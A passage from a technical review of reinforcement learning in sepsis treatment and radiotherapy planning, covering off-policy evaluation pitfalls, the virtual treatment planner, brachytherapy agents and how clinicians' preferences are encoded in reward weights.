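| All | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treated exactly as the learned policy recommends | 25 | 3.7 |
| Treated exactly as clinicians most often treat each state | 167 | 6 |

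Even a policy that copies the clinicians' commonest choices matches only 4% of the patients, and short stays are heavily over-represented among them.

Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that the AI Clinician takes its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. This helps only a little, because a single disagreement can still cut a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400. That figure assumes that the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions and that clinicians chose the recommended action as often as the one in the record.

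### One dose decision and 67 patients

ARCliDS's lung patients face only one dose decision, so the number of useful records does not shrink with every step, but there are only 67 patients to start with. If clinicians had used ten dose levels equally often, a fixed recommendation would match the recorded dose of about seven patients. At the pneumonitis rate in those records, about 24%, one or two of the seven would have had the complication. The estimated rate would have a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points.

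Clinicians use some doses more often than others, so a recommendation close to the usual dose would match more patients, and an unusual one might match none. Merging the ten levels into three bands would raise the number of matches to about 22. But if the bands covered ARCliDS's range of 1.5 to 4 Gy, each would span about 0.8 Gy per fraction, or 8 Gy over the last ten fractions. The estimate could not show which dose within a band was better, and choosing between those doses is much of the agent's task.

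However many records match, the weights cannot correct for reasons that doctors did not record.

### Why giving no treatment scored well

Komorowski and colleagues also scored a policy that never gave either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy had scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model. Gottesman and colleagues had also found, in their own data, that one weighted method ranked never treating above every other policy, including the learned one.

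Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this score does not measure the value of treatment. Only untreated patients match a policy of never treating, and they were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended vasopressors more often than the clinicians gave them.

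The reply explains the odd result, but the worry remains. A policy can gain from this bias just by treating the sickest patients differently from how clinicians did, without withholding treatment from everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 20 are critically ill and half of them die. A new policy treats the mildly ill exactly as the clinicians did and gives the critically ill nothing, which no clinician ever did.

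| | Patients who count | Estimated death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | All 100 | 14% |
| New policy | The 80 mildly ill | 5% |

The new policy would probably kill most critically ill patients, yet weighted importance sampling makes it look far safer than the clinicians' treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes this failure, and its authors chose not to use any statistical off-policy evaluation.

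A high score is weak evidence that the AI Clinician's policy is good, because a dangerous policy can get one too. None of this proves that the policy is bad.

### The other objections and the replies

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to give very little treatment to the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records link treatment with death and contain almost no untreated cases for comparison. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times. In their reply, they add that more than 5% of recorded decisions agreed with the AI Clinician in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, agreement was 5% or lower. Even 5% is low, because two decisions in a row at that rate would leave only 25 matching records out of 10,000.

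**Unrecorded reasons.** Palmer (2019) found it hard to tell whether the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid reflected a real benefit or only an association. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, illustrate the problem in their reply to Jeter and colleagues. Jeter's group had built their own version of the agent and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while that agent recommended nothing. Komorowski's group reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on different patients. They also found it strange that the patient's doctors had tolerated such low pressure, and thought "external factors" probably explained it. Those factors were not in the data, and they acknowledge that their own data might include similar patients.

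The policy works in four-hour steps, but vasopressors act almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug, and the pressure can recover. Jeter and colleagues warn that the summary of that step could show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and that an agent could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise with the available data. Shorter steps would describe the patient better but add more decisions per stay, which would leave fewer records matching the policy unless agreement between doctors and the policy rose enough to compensate.

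Jeter and colleagues wanted the agent to earn rewards for keeping blood pressure at a safe level, not only at the end. Komorowski and colleagues reply that improving such numbers has sometimes led to worse survival in trials, and that patients care about surviving. Their argument is stronger on the choice of objective, and RTOG 0617 shows how badly a short-term measure can mislead. But a single reward after a dozen or more decisions gives the agent little information about which decision helped. Gottesman and colleagues list this among the main reasons evaluation is unreliable in sepsis.

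Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour with 500 different groupings. By their criterion, the AI Clinician was clearly better than the clinicians in only 66.4% of the runs.

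An agent's behavior also depends on which actions it can choose. An agent that could only decide when to put patients on a breathing tube chose to do so far more often than doctors did, because it identified patients who needed help and a breathing tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues let the agent also give fluids and vasopressors. ARCliDS is similarly limited, since it can change a patient's dose but not the target or the drugs.

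Komorowski and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on importance weights. Patients died least often when their doses had been close to the agent's, and more often as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and got much the same U-shaped curve. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to be right. For the same reason, better outcomes among patients whose clinicians chose doses close to ARCliDS's would not show that ARCliDS's doses were better.

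### What doctors did with the advice

Off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if doctors followed every recommendation exactly. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians use the AI Clinician on real patients' records and found that many did not follow it exactly. Some ignored it, some relied on it, and others decided case by case whether to accept or override the whole recommendation. A fourth group negotiated, accepting part of a recommendation and changing or delaying the rest. For example, a doctor who takes the agent's fluid dose but halves its vasopressor dose is following a policy that nobody has evaluated.

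The AI Clinician also supplied the advice in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. For the same patients, doctors who saw its recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from those of doctors who saw none. This average counts differences in both directions, so it does not show whether the doses moved towards the AI Clinician's. Adding an explanation had no clear effect. Neither the doctors' attitude to AI nor their experience reliably predicted how closely they followed the recommendation.

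For their 2026 experiment with imperfect advice, Sivaraman and colleagues used a different sepsis model and compared its off-policy score with specialists' judgement. The model scored significantly higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients. Its advantage was significantly smaller among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Its estimated value for these patients was below the clinicians', although chance could explain this difference. The researchers then asked five sepsis specialists to rate every possible treatment for six complex cases. Doctors working without the model chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model.

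Doctors who saw a single recommendation reached 56.3%, which was not a statistically clear improvement on working alone. They moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good. When it was poor, they partly compensated by choosing a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. The good average score had therefore hidden weak advice in the cases where doctors most needed help, and the doctors corrected only some of it.

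### Staying close to recorded practice

Some of the AI Clinician authors also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The paper suggests that readers of such studies ask whether the agent had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients actually informed the estimate, and whether the agent will behave as intended with new patients. It concludes that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

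Conservative offline learning builds this advice into training. In one simple version, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ log π_old(a|s),

where Q is the predicted reward, π_old is the share of clinicians who chose that action for similar patients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for unusual choices. In an invented radiotherapy example, the agent has two doses to choose from:

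| Dose per fraction | Predicted reward | Clinicians who chose it | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gy | 0.50 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 3.5 Gy | 0.58 | 2% | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The agent recommends 3.5 Gy with the weak penalty and 2 Gy with the strong one. The penalty guards against predictions based on very few patients, and it raises the effective sample size because the policy's choices match more of the records. But someone has to choose λ, and in this example that choice determines the dose.

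Even a policy close to clinical practice can differ from most patient records over a series of decisions. The model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested in 2026 matched clinicians' fluid decisions 67.6% of the time and their vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time. If those matches were independent, fewer than 1% of records would agree with the model on both treatments at all ten of ten decisions.

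The penalty also does not correct for confounding by indication, since a high dose that doctors often gave to fit patients is both common in the records and associated with survival. A "conservative" agent stays close to the records, which may not be medically cautious. For example, an agent that stayed close to the records of the Michigan PET trial would avoid 60 Gy, the dose with better survival in RTOG 0617.

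Other methods estimate how much unrecorded variables could matter. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates a policy's value in the worst case, assuming that patients' true chances of getting better or worse differ from the recorded ones by up to a chosen factor. With simulated sepsis patients, one estimate fell from 0.53 when the researchers took the records at face value to 0.34 when they allowed a factor of 4. A policy that still looks good in the worst case deserves more confidence, but researchers cannot tell from the data which factor is realistic.

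*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses how to evaluate a policy when part of the patient's state is missing from the records. It also used a sepsis simulator, in which the correct answer could be calculated. The new policy was worse than the one that had generated the records. With real records, there is no such answer to check against.

Recent studies have extended the approach to other drugs. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, published in August 2026, covers steroids and uses data from several centres, but it is also retrospective. Sivaraman and colleagues list a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, among those that evaluated an agent's advice only retrospectively and on average. The examples of radiotherapy dose scheduling in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* come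 from agents trained on simulated tumours.

That review ranks medical AI by how researchers have tested it: on past data from one source, on past data from elsewhere, on new patients without influencing their care, and finally in trials where it influences care. The AI Clinician's 2018 results reached the second level, and Nagendran and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that a prospective evaluation was under way.

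Running an agent silently alongside normal care would catch some faults that are hard to detect in past records. The AI Clinician's training data, for example, included some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. A silent test would also show how often the agent disagrees with current doctors, and specialists could review those cases. But patients would still receive the doctors' doses, so the outcomes of the agent's doses would remain unknown until a trial assigned some patients to receive them.

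## The virtual treatment planner, an agent that adjusts planning priorities

An agent that designs treatment plans can try any action in simulation, unlike the AI Clinician. Since 2019, Xun Jia, Chenyang Shen and colleagues have used simulation to train the virtual treatment planner, which operates a planning system in place of a human. It changes only the numbers a human planner would enter, mainly the priorities of the dose goals and, in some versions, the dose limits.

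### One planning episode

*Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes an episode, which is one complete attempt at a plan for a prostate patient. The agent observes dose-volume histograms for the target, bladder and rectum, each sampled at 100 points. For each structure, it can adjust a priority, a dose limit and the share of the volume to which the limit applies. At each step it raises or lowers one of these nine settings by a preset factor, so it has 18 possible actions. The planning system then re-optimizes the plan and returns new histograms.

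The first plan scored 2 out of 9. It overdosed the bladder and part of the rectum and had a hot spot in the target. The agent lowered the bladder's dose limit, which raised the score to 4. It then lowered the rectum's limit, but this made the target even hotter. Over the next 14 steps it reduced the priorities of both organs, lowered the target's upper limit and raised the target's priority, until the plan scored 9.

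The score comes from ProKnow, a commercial system for grading plans. *Improving Efficiency of Training a Virtual Treatment Planner Network* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine criteria for a prescription of 79.2 Gy, each worth up to one point. A plan earns the full point for the first bladder criterion if less than 15% of the bladder receives 80 Gy, and nothing if more than 20% does. Between those limits the score falls linearly, so 17% earns 0.6. Three more criteria cover the bladder at lower doses, four cover the rectum, and the last covers the hottest 0.03 cubic centimetres of the target. Target coverage needs no criterion because the planning system forces 95% of the target to receive the prescribed dose.

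The reward for each step is the change in the score:

r = score(new plan) − score(old plan).

Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel out, so the rewards in the example add up to 9 − 2 = 7. The agent therefore gets the most reward by finishing with the highest possible score, and a step that lowers the score is worthwhile if later steps raise it by more. Abrar and colleagues also discount each later reward by 1%, which slightly favours reaching a good plan quickly.

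### From five settings to a commercial planning system

The first version, in 2019, adjusted organ priorities for cervical cancer patients having brachytherapy, which places a radioactive source inside the body. A version for external radiotherapy of the prostate followed in 2020. Both used planning systems the researchers had written themselves.

Training was slow because most random adjustments make a plan worse and each one requires a new optimization. Shen and colleagues sped it up with three rules from human planners. Under these rules, if the target scored half a point or less, the agent would raise the priority of limiting the target's overdose. Otherwise, it would work on the bladder or the rectum, whichever scored lower, if that score was two points or less. Early in training, the agent followed the rules 70% of the time when they applied, and less often later. The researchers trained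 it on 10 patients, used 5 to monitor progress and tested it on another 59.

| Method | Training time | Average score, 59 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Starting plans | None | 4.97 |
| Rules alone | None | 7.81 |
| Agent without rules, 8 rounds | 13 hours | 5.87 |
| Agent without rules, 100 rounds | 172 hours | 8.43 |
| Agent guided by rules, 8 rounds | 13 hours | 8.82 |

The rules alone left two patients with scores below 1, but they still guided the agent towards useful actions, and the trained agent outperformed the rules.

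This version had only five settings, and its network grew with every setting added. Shen, Chen and Jia (2021), in *A hierarchical deep reinforcement learning framework for intelligent automatic treatment planning*, divided the decision among three networks. One picks the structure that needs improvement, the second picks a setting for that structure, and the third raises or lowers it. According to *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, this agent averaged 8.76 out of 9 for conventional prostate plans and 137.89 out of 150, on a longer list of criteria, for stereotactic treatment, which uses a few large fractions.

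In a conference abstract, *AI Agent Competing with Human in Planning Challenge*, Shen, Men and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that earlier versions handled fairly simple tasks on "unrealistic in-house" planning systems. The planner moved gradually to Eclipse, a commercial system. In *The development of a deep reinforcement learning network*, Sprouts, Gao and colleagues (2022) raised the average score of 50 test cases from 6.18 to 8.14 in their own system. They tried only two cases in Eclipse, where the scores rose from 8 to 8.4 in one and 8.7 in the other.

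For head-and-neck cancer, small differences between the doses calculated by the two systems caused problems, so Gao, Park and Jia (2024), in *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy*, trained the agent in Eclipse. To keep training manageable, they gave it much less to decide. The plan had 47 dose goals with a total of 141 settings. They used a dosimetrist's expertise to fix 36 of the goals completely, so much of the planning skill was already in the set-up before the agent started. The agent adjusted only eight priorities, some of which covered more than one goal.

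### Scores against human planners

The group has compared its agents with human planners in contests and on plans used in clinics. All the scores below are out of 150, but the scoring criteria differ for prostate and head-and-neck plans. The prostate results come from *Implementation and evaluation of an intelligent automatic treatment planning robot* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2023), and the head-and-neck results come from the 2024 study.

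| Comparison | Agent | Human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate contest, one patient | 142.1 (third place) | Median 134.6 |
| 20 prostate patients, fixed beams | 110.6 | 110.4 |
| 16 prostate patients, rotating beam | 126.2 | 125.4 |
| Head-and-neck contest, one patient | 139.08 (21st place) | Average 127.32 |
| 20 head-and-neck patients | 125.33 | 117.76 |

The American Association of Medical Dosimetrists ran both contests. The prostate contest took place in 2016, and years later the researchers compared their agent with the entries that used the same technique. They entered the head-and-neck contest while it was under way in 2023, against 149 human plans.

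In the second phase of that contest, the patient had lost 16.5% of his body weight by the fourth week of treatment, and entrants had to produce a new acceptable plan as fast as possible. The agent came first with 15 minutes, compared with an average of 2.6 hours. One of the researchers, a certified dosimetrist, also entered and took 30 minutes. The agent's time excludes training, and the agent started from the settings of its own first plan.

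Gao and colleagues had trained the head-and-neck agent only on the contest patient, so the contest shows how well it can search for a plan on a case it has practised extensively. The 20 clinical patients are a better test of whether its skill carries over, and on average it did well. It did notably worse on a patient who needed treatment on only one side of the neck and whose target overlapped the brachial plexus (the nerves that supply the arm), a situation unlike anything in its training.

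The agent's seven-point lead over the clinical plans is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent was inferior and obtained p = 0.069, just above their threshold of 0.05, so they could not rule it out. They also list the dose to the pharyngeal constrictor, a muscle used in swallowing, among the agent's significant successes, but the average score they report for it is lower for the agent (3.15) than for the clinical plans (4.21).

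A more basic problem is that the agent was trained to maximize this score, while the human planners followed their hospital's guidelines and their physicians' requests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a higher score does not guarantee a better plan for the patient. The contests are fairer in this respect because everyone tried to maximize the same score.

### One training patient and 80 others

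Abrar and colleagues replaced Q-learning with ACER (actor-critic with experience replay). The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates how much reward the action will bring. ACER also stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Older versions of the policy took those steps, so ACER weights them by the kind of probability ratio used in off-policy evaluation, capped at 10. Errors in these weights matter less here than they did for sepsis, because the agent constantly makes new plans and gets feedback on them.

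They trained the agent on one prostate patient, starting each episode from different random settings, and used two more patients to decide which version to keep. They then tested it on 80 other patients from three data sets, planning many of them from several starting points. About 93% of the 316 final plans reached a score of 9, and none scored below 7. On 49 patients from the same data set as the training patient, the average score was 8.85, compared with 8.14 for the agent that Sprouts and colleagues had trained.

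One patient is enough to train the agent because it observes only three curves, not anatomy, and generates its own experience by planning the same patient's treatment repeatedly. Even so, its performance on the two validation patients became unstable after about 200,000 training steps, which Abrar and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the training patient.

They also tested whether tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the histograms could mislead the agents. Changes too small to see misled the older Q-learning agent in 30% of 30 plans but never misled the ACER agent. Changes a hundred times as large misled the ACER agent in 53% of plans.

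### What the explainability study found

Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025), in *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*, examined six versions of the ACER agent saved at different points in its training. Each version planned treatment for 39 patients, five times per patient. They describe their study as the first to apply explainable AI to automatic planning, although Shen, Chen and Jia (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Intelligent Automatic Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy*, had already tried to interpret the hierarchical agent's decisions.

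The method, called integrated gradients, divides the probability of an action among the inputs that produced it. It compares the real input *x* with a baseline *x′*, here all zeros, and moves from one to the other in small steps. The contribution of input *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the way,

where *F* is the probability of the action. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the agent lowers the rectum's dose limit with a probability of 0.80 for the real plan and 0.06 for the baseline, the method distributes the difference of 0.74 over the points of the three histograms and the agent's internal memory.

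As training went on, the points where an organ exceeded its limit contributed more to the action the agent favoured. Later versions also mainly adjusted the priorities and left most other settings alone. For example, when the target and the bladder were both getting too much dose, they tended to lower the priority of the rectum, which made the other two goals count for more. Abrar and colleagues compare this strategy to that of experienced planners, who also change only a few important settings.

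| Training steps | Plans with full score, of 195 | Average steps to a full score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 143 | 22.4 |
| 120,500 | 176 | 18.0 |
| 160,000 | 191 | 13.7 |
| 180,000 | 177 | 12.2 |
| 200,000 | 185 | 14.0 |

The group had chosen the version from step 120,500 for its earlier tests, but several later versions performed better. The last two versions relied too heavily on raising the target's priority, which saved steps but left them less able to handle patients who needed a different adjustment.

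The explanation is only partial. Abrar and colleagues measured how closely the contributions of the three structures matched the reductions in overdose that followed, and the versions scored between 0.25 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The memory also influenced the choices, and nobody knows what its numbers represent. The baseline is another problem. Its histograms are all zeros, which describes a treatment that delivers no radiation, and the later versions already favored some actions in that impossible situation.

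Even a perfect attribution would show only which inputs changed the agent's choice. Planners could use it to find out whether the agent reacts to the wrong part of a curve before they rely on it, but they still wouldn't know whether the score is a good description of what the patient needs. The researchers suggest that human planners could follow the attributions and step in when a decision looks unreasonable, but checking the finished dose would probably be easier than checking a dozen or more intermediate steps.

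### Why practice is safer here than in choosing a dose

The ACER agent trained for up to 250,000 steps. Many of these steps produced bad plans, but no patient was treated with them. The planning system can calculate the result of every action for the same patient, so confounding by indication does not arise.

These calculations rest on well-tested physics. Jafar and Jia add that the planning system models the machine's limits, which keeps the agent's plans deliverable. The simulation still has to match the clinic's own system, as the head-and-neck agent showed. It also assumes that the patient's anatomy does not change after the scan.

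An oncologist can also reject a bad plan before treatment, whereas a wrong prediction by ARCliDS may not become apparent for months or years. But the physics calculation predicts only the dose. Whether that dose is good for the patient depends on how well the score describes benefit and harm, and training cannot correct a mistake in the score.

### Three plans with the same score

Suppose a planning system produces three plans for a prostate cancer patient, and each plan is graded on the nine criteria of Shen and colleagues. In each plan, the hottest 0.03 cubic centimetres of the target receive 84 Gy, just below the 84.4 Gy at which the score starts to fall. The plans also meet every limit for the bladder and the rectum.

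| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest part of the target | 84 Gy | 84 Gy | 84 Gy |
| Rectum receiving 75 Gy or more | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Location of the hot spot | Outer prostate, away from the rectum | Around the urethra | Where the target's margin overlaps the rectal wall |
| Score | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Where a reviewer could notice it | Dose on the scan | Dose on the scan | Dose on the scan and rectal histogram |

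Most oncologists would prefer plan A. Plan B gives the extra dose to the urethra, which runs through the prostate and is not among the scored organs. Its three histograms can be identical to plan A's, so the agent cannot distinguish the two plans, even with more training. Plan C's histograms differ because the rectum's curve extends to higher doses, but no rectal criterion covers doses above 75 Gy, so the agent isn't trained to avoid this plan.

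Plans also earn no extra credit for improvements beyond the score's limits. A plan that gives 75 Gy to 14% of the rectum earns the same point as one that gives it to 4%, and the agent stops as soon as the plan scores 9. When more than nine in ten plans have full marks, the score is no help in choosing between them.

Gao and colleagues found a real example among their head-and-neck patients. The agent's plan scored 130.86, compared with 108.29 for the clinical plan, and better spared the salivary glands, the spinal cord and several other organs. But it also had larger hot spots in the two targets prescribed 60 and 57 Gy. The contest's only limit on hot spots was 69 Gy overall, so a region prescribed 57 Gy could receive 68 Gy, 19% too much, without breaking it. The human planner had kept the dose even in all the targets, as the hospital's guidelines required. Gao and colleagues concluded that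 the hot spots in the agent's plan might not be clinically acceptable, despite its much higher score.

The agent had systematically let the dose within the targets become uneven, which allowed it to fall more steeply at their edges, protecting the organs and raising the plan's score. Adding a criterion for evenness would correct this particular fault, and Gao and colleagues also want to include a model of physicians' judgement. Until then, a reviewer has to look for problems the score doesn't measure. Jafar and Jia point out that current agents also have no good way to take a physician's feedback, so an oncologist who objects to a hot spot would need a human planner to deal with it.

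### Two brachytherapy agents

Brachytherapy is a useful test of whether the approach generalizes, because the dose is very uneven and the needles or applicators are positioned differently in each patient. The planner mainly decides how long the source stays at each position.

In *Automated Treatment Planning for Interstitial HDR Brachytherapy for Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer*, Moradi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a Q-learning agent on seven patients to adjust planning priorities and tested it on nine. The average plan score rose from 91.86% for the clinical plans to 93.89%. Most of this gain came from two patients, and the score fell slightly for five of the nine. The share of the main target receiving at least twice the prescribed dose dropped from about 24% to 18%.

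The agent achieved some of this by allowing more dose to the rectum, which rose in all nine patients, from an average of 68% of the individual limit to 84%. Every plan stayed within the rectal limit, so an oncologist might well accept the trade-off, but Moradi and colleagues' description of "improvements in dose conformity and OAR sparing" does not apply to the rectum. In one patient, the small bowel dose was already at 113% of its limit in the clinical plan. The agent's plan raised it to 120%, yet scored three points higher than the clinical plan.

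Wang, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Automatic Treatment Planning using Reinforcement Learning for High-dose-rate Prostate Brachytherapy*, went beyond adjusting priorities by training an agent to decide where up to 18 needles should go and how long the source should stay at each position, before the physician inserts any needles. They trained it on one patient and tested it on ten, and it takes about five minutes per plan. In the test patients, its plans used 10.8 needles on average, compared with 12.6 in the clinical plans. The share of the prostate receiving at least 150% of the prescribed dose was 27%, compared with 34% in the clinical plans, and the dose to the urethra was 112% of the prescription, compared with 117%.

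Average target coverage was similar, but the agent's plans missed the goal of covering 95% of the prostate in four of the ten patients, compared with one for the clinical plans. The reason is the reward, which subtracts five points for each percentage point of missing coverage and one for each percentage point of urethral dose above 110%. For one patient, the agent cut the urethral dose from 122.1% to 109.7% and let coverage drop from 97.3% to 94.3%. The lower urethral dose added 12.1 points to the reward, while the lost coverage subtracted only 5.8.

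## How clinicians' preferences are put into the objective

The needle-planning agent gave up target coverage because of how its designers had weighted coverage against urethral dose. Every planning agent needs weights like these, and they have to come from clinicians, who don't normally think about their preferences as numbers. Researchers at Duke University have tried several ways of getting these weights since 2019.

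### The Duke planning bots

The first Duke bot planned treatment for pancreatic cancer in five large fractions. The tumour lies close to the bowel, duodenum and stomach, so planners have to trade coverage of the tumour against the dose to these organs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable planning bot for pancreas stereotactic body radiation therapy*, describe how they turned this work into states, actions and rewards. The state lists how far each dose is from its goal. The 19 actions are steps that the clinic's planners often take, such as adding a dose limit to the stomach plus a 6 mm margin. The reward is the improvement in a score:

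S = −Σ Wᵢ · (excess over soft limit *i*) − Σ Wⱼ · (excess over hard limit *j*)².

The liver and kidneys have soft limits, and the spinal cord, bowel, duodenum and stomach have hard ones. Going twice as far over a soft limit doubles the penalty, while going twice as far over a hard limit quadruples it. Physicians on the research team reviewed the weights *W*, which follow the clinic's practice of covering as much of the high-dose target as the hard limits allow.

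The bot's plans for 24 test patients met all the clinic's limits for organs at risk. Each took about 7 minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. Average coverage of the high-dose target was almost the same as in the clinical plans (94.6% against 94.7%), but it varied more between patients (standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points against 1.2). The bot also let dose spill from the larger target into tissue not on the list of organs, probably because the score didn't penalize this. Zhang and colleagues note that different weights would produce bots that make different trade-offs, but each new bot would need about five days of training.

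The group then moved on to head-and-neck cancer. *A reinforcement learning agent for head and neck intensity-modulated radiation therapy* (2024) describes a bot with goals for only three organs, the two parotids and the oral cavity. Yang, Wu and colleagues added the larynx and pharynx in *Automated treatment planning with deep reinforcement learning for head-and-neck (HN) cancer* (2024). Yang's dissertation, *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026), gives the weights: 4 for the target, 1 for each parotid, 0.8 for the oral cavity, and 0.4 each for the larynx and pharynx. Experienced medical physicists reviewed these weights.

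Across 100 test patients, the agent lowered the average median dose to the right parotid from 15.7 Gy in the clinical plans to 12.2 Gy, and to the pharynx from 35.5 to 32.1 Gy. It raised the average median dose to the larynx from 23.7 to 27.3 Gy. A low weight on the larynx favors this kind of exchange, but a physician treating a singer might reject it. Yang did not search for the best weights and acknowledges that they can differ between patients.

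### A switch for sparing one parotid or both

Patients can avoid severe dry mouth if one parotid gland receives less than 20 Gy on average, or if both receive less than 25 Gy. When a tumour is close to one gland, the physician may choose not to spare that gland in order to protect the other and the organs nearby. There is no standard protocol for this decision. In *Reinforcement learning-driven automated head and neck simultaneous integrated boost (SIB) radiation therapy*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the user make it.

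The last of the 26 numbers in the agent's state is the user's choice of which parotids to spare: 0 for both, 1 for the left only and 2 for the right only. If the user chooses one side, the weight of the other parotid in the reward falls from 1 to 0.1. The agent trains with all three settings, so a user can switch between them without retraining it.

The reward contains another judgement that the user cannot change. Each extra gray to a parotid adds a penalty of 0.4 points below 20 Gy, 1 point between 20 and 30 Gy, and only 0.2 points above 30 Gy. The designers thus treated a gland whose dose cannot be brought below 30 Gy as largely lost. The table applies the parotid terms of Yang's formula to the one patient for whom the dissertation compares two settings. Lower penalties are better.

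| Plan | Left parotid | Right parotid | Cost when sparing both | Cost when sparing the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical plan | 20.0 Gy | 54.2 Gy | 2.8 | −5.1 |
| Agent, left only | 12.8 Gy | 57.5 Gy | 0.6 | −7.9 |
| Agent, both | 23.6 Gy | 25.5 Gy | −2.9 | −2.5 |

The switch worked as intended, because each of the agent's plans has the lowest cost under its own setting. The physician had asked to spare only the left parotid, but might have reconsidered after seeing the third plan, which more than halves the dose to the right one. Yang describes that plan's drawback as a slight increase in dose to the left parotid, but the dose is almost 11 Gy higher than in the agent's other plan. Yang also doesn't report this patient's doses to the oral cavity, larynx and pharynx, which a physician would want to know before deciding whether to spare only one parotid.

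The test set had 44 patients. In the 33 whose physicians had spared both parotids, the agent's doses were close to those in the clinical plans. In the other 11, the average dose to the spared gland was 19.9 Gy in the agent's plans and 17.8 Gy in the clinical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers set the switch to match what each patient's physician had done, so these tests do not show how physicians would use it.

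A later system in Yang's dissertation keeps preferences out of training. A neural network learned from 76,800 randomly chosen adjustments how each kind of adjustment affects a plan. During planning, the system predicts the result of every available adjustment and picks the one with the best score. Anyone can change the weights in that score without retraining the network, so a physician could ask for more protection of the larynx. In 40 test patients, the system's plans were about as good as the clinical ones. But Yang changed only the parotid weights, and no physician tried the system.

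### Scores and trade-off surfaces

Other researchers have asked clinicians for different kinds of judgement.

| Method | What the clinician does | What the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | States dose limits | How many points each violation costs |
| Trade-off surface | Chooses among feasible plans | Nothing beyond the choice |
| Inverse optimization | Nothing new; past plans serve as data | The priorities behind those plans |
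| Approval prediction | Nothing new; past decisions serve as data | The chance that a physician would accept a plan |
| Instructions | Says what to change | Which settings to change, and by how much |

Designers can easily build a score from a written protocol. For example, Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025) based their agent's reward on a 150-point plan score in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning*. But a protocol usually lists the limits a plan should meet, not how far a physician would relax one limit to better meet another, so the designer has to estimate those trade-offs. Testing the agent with the same score cannot show whether the estimates match physicians' preferences.

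Physicians can avoid setting numerical weights by using a trade-off surface, the set of plans in which no dose can improve without making another worse. They move along it until the balance looks right. Calculating these plans takes time, so *Generating Pareto optimal dose distributions for radiation therapy treatment planning* (2019) trained a neural network to predict them for prostate patients as soon as the physician has outlined the organs. *Demo* (2025) gives the user a slider for each structure. In its example, favouring the organs over an even dose in the target lowers the maximum dose to the spinal cord from 38.3 to 34.2 Gy. These doses are predictions, and a planning system still has to produce a plan that achieves them.

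*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* tested whether physicians like the plans they choose on a trade-off surface. Physicians made their own plans and later compared them with the clinical plans without knowing which was which. In the ten prostate cases, the physician who had made the plan preferred the clinical plan six times and their own twice. In the 12 brain tumour cases, they preferred the clinical plan six times and their own three times. The clinical plans may simply have been better made, but a physician's choice on a trade-off surface is apparently not a fixed record of what they want. In one brain tumour case, the physician wanted to go back and look for a plan halfway between the two.

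### Inferring priorities from a chosen plan

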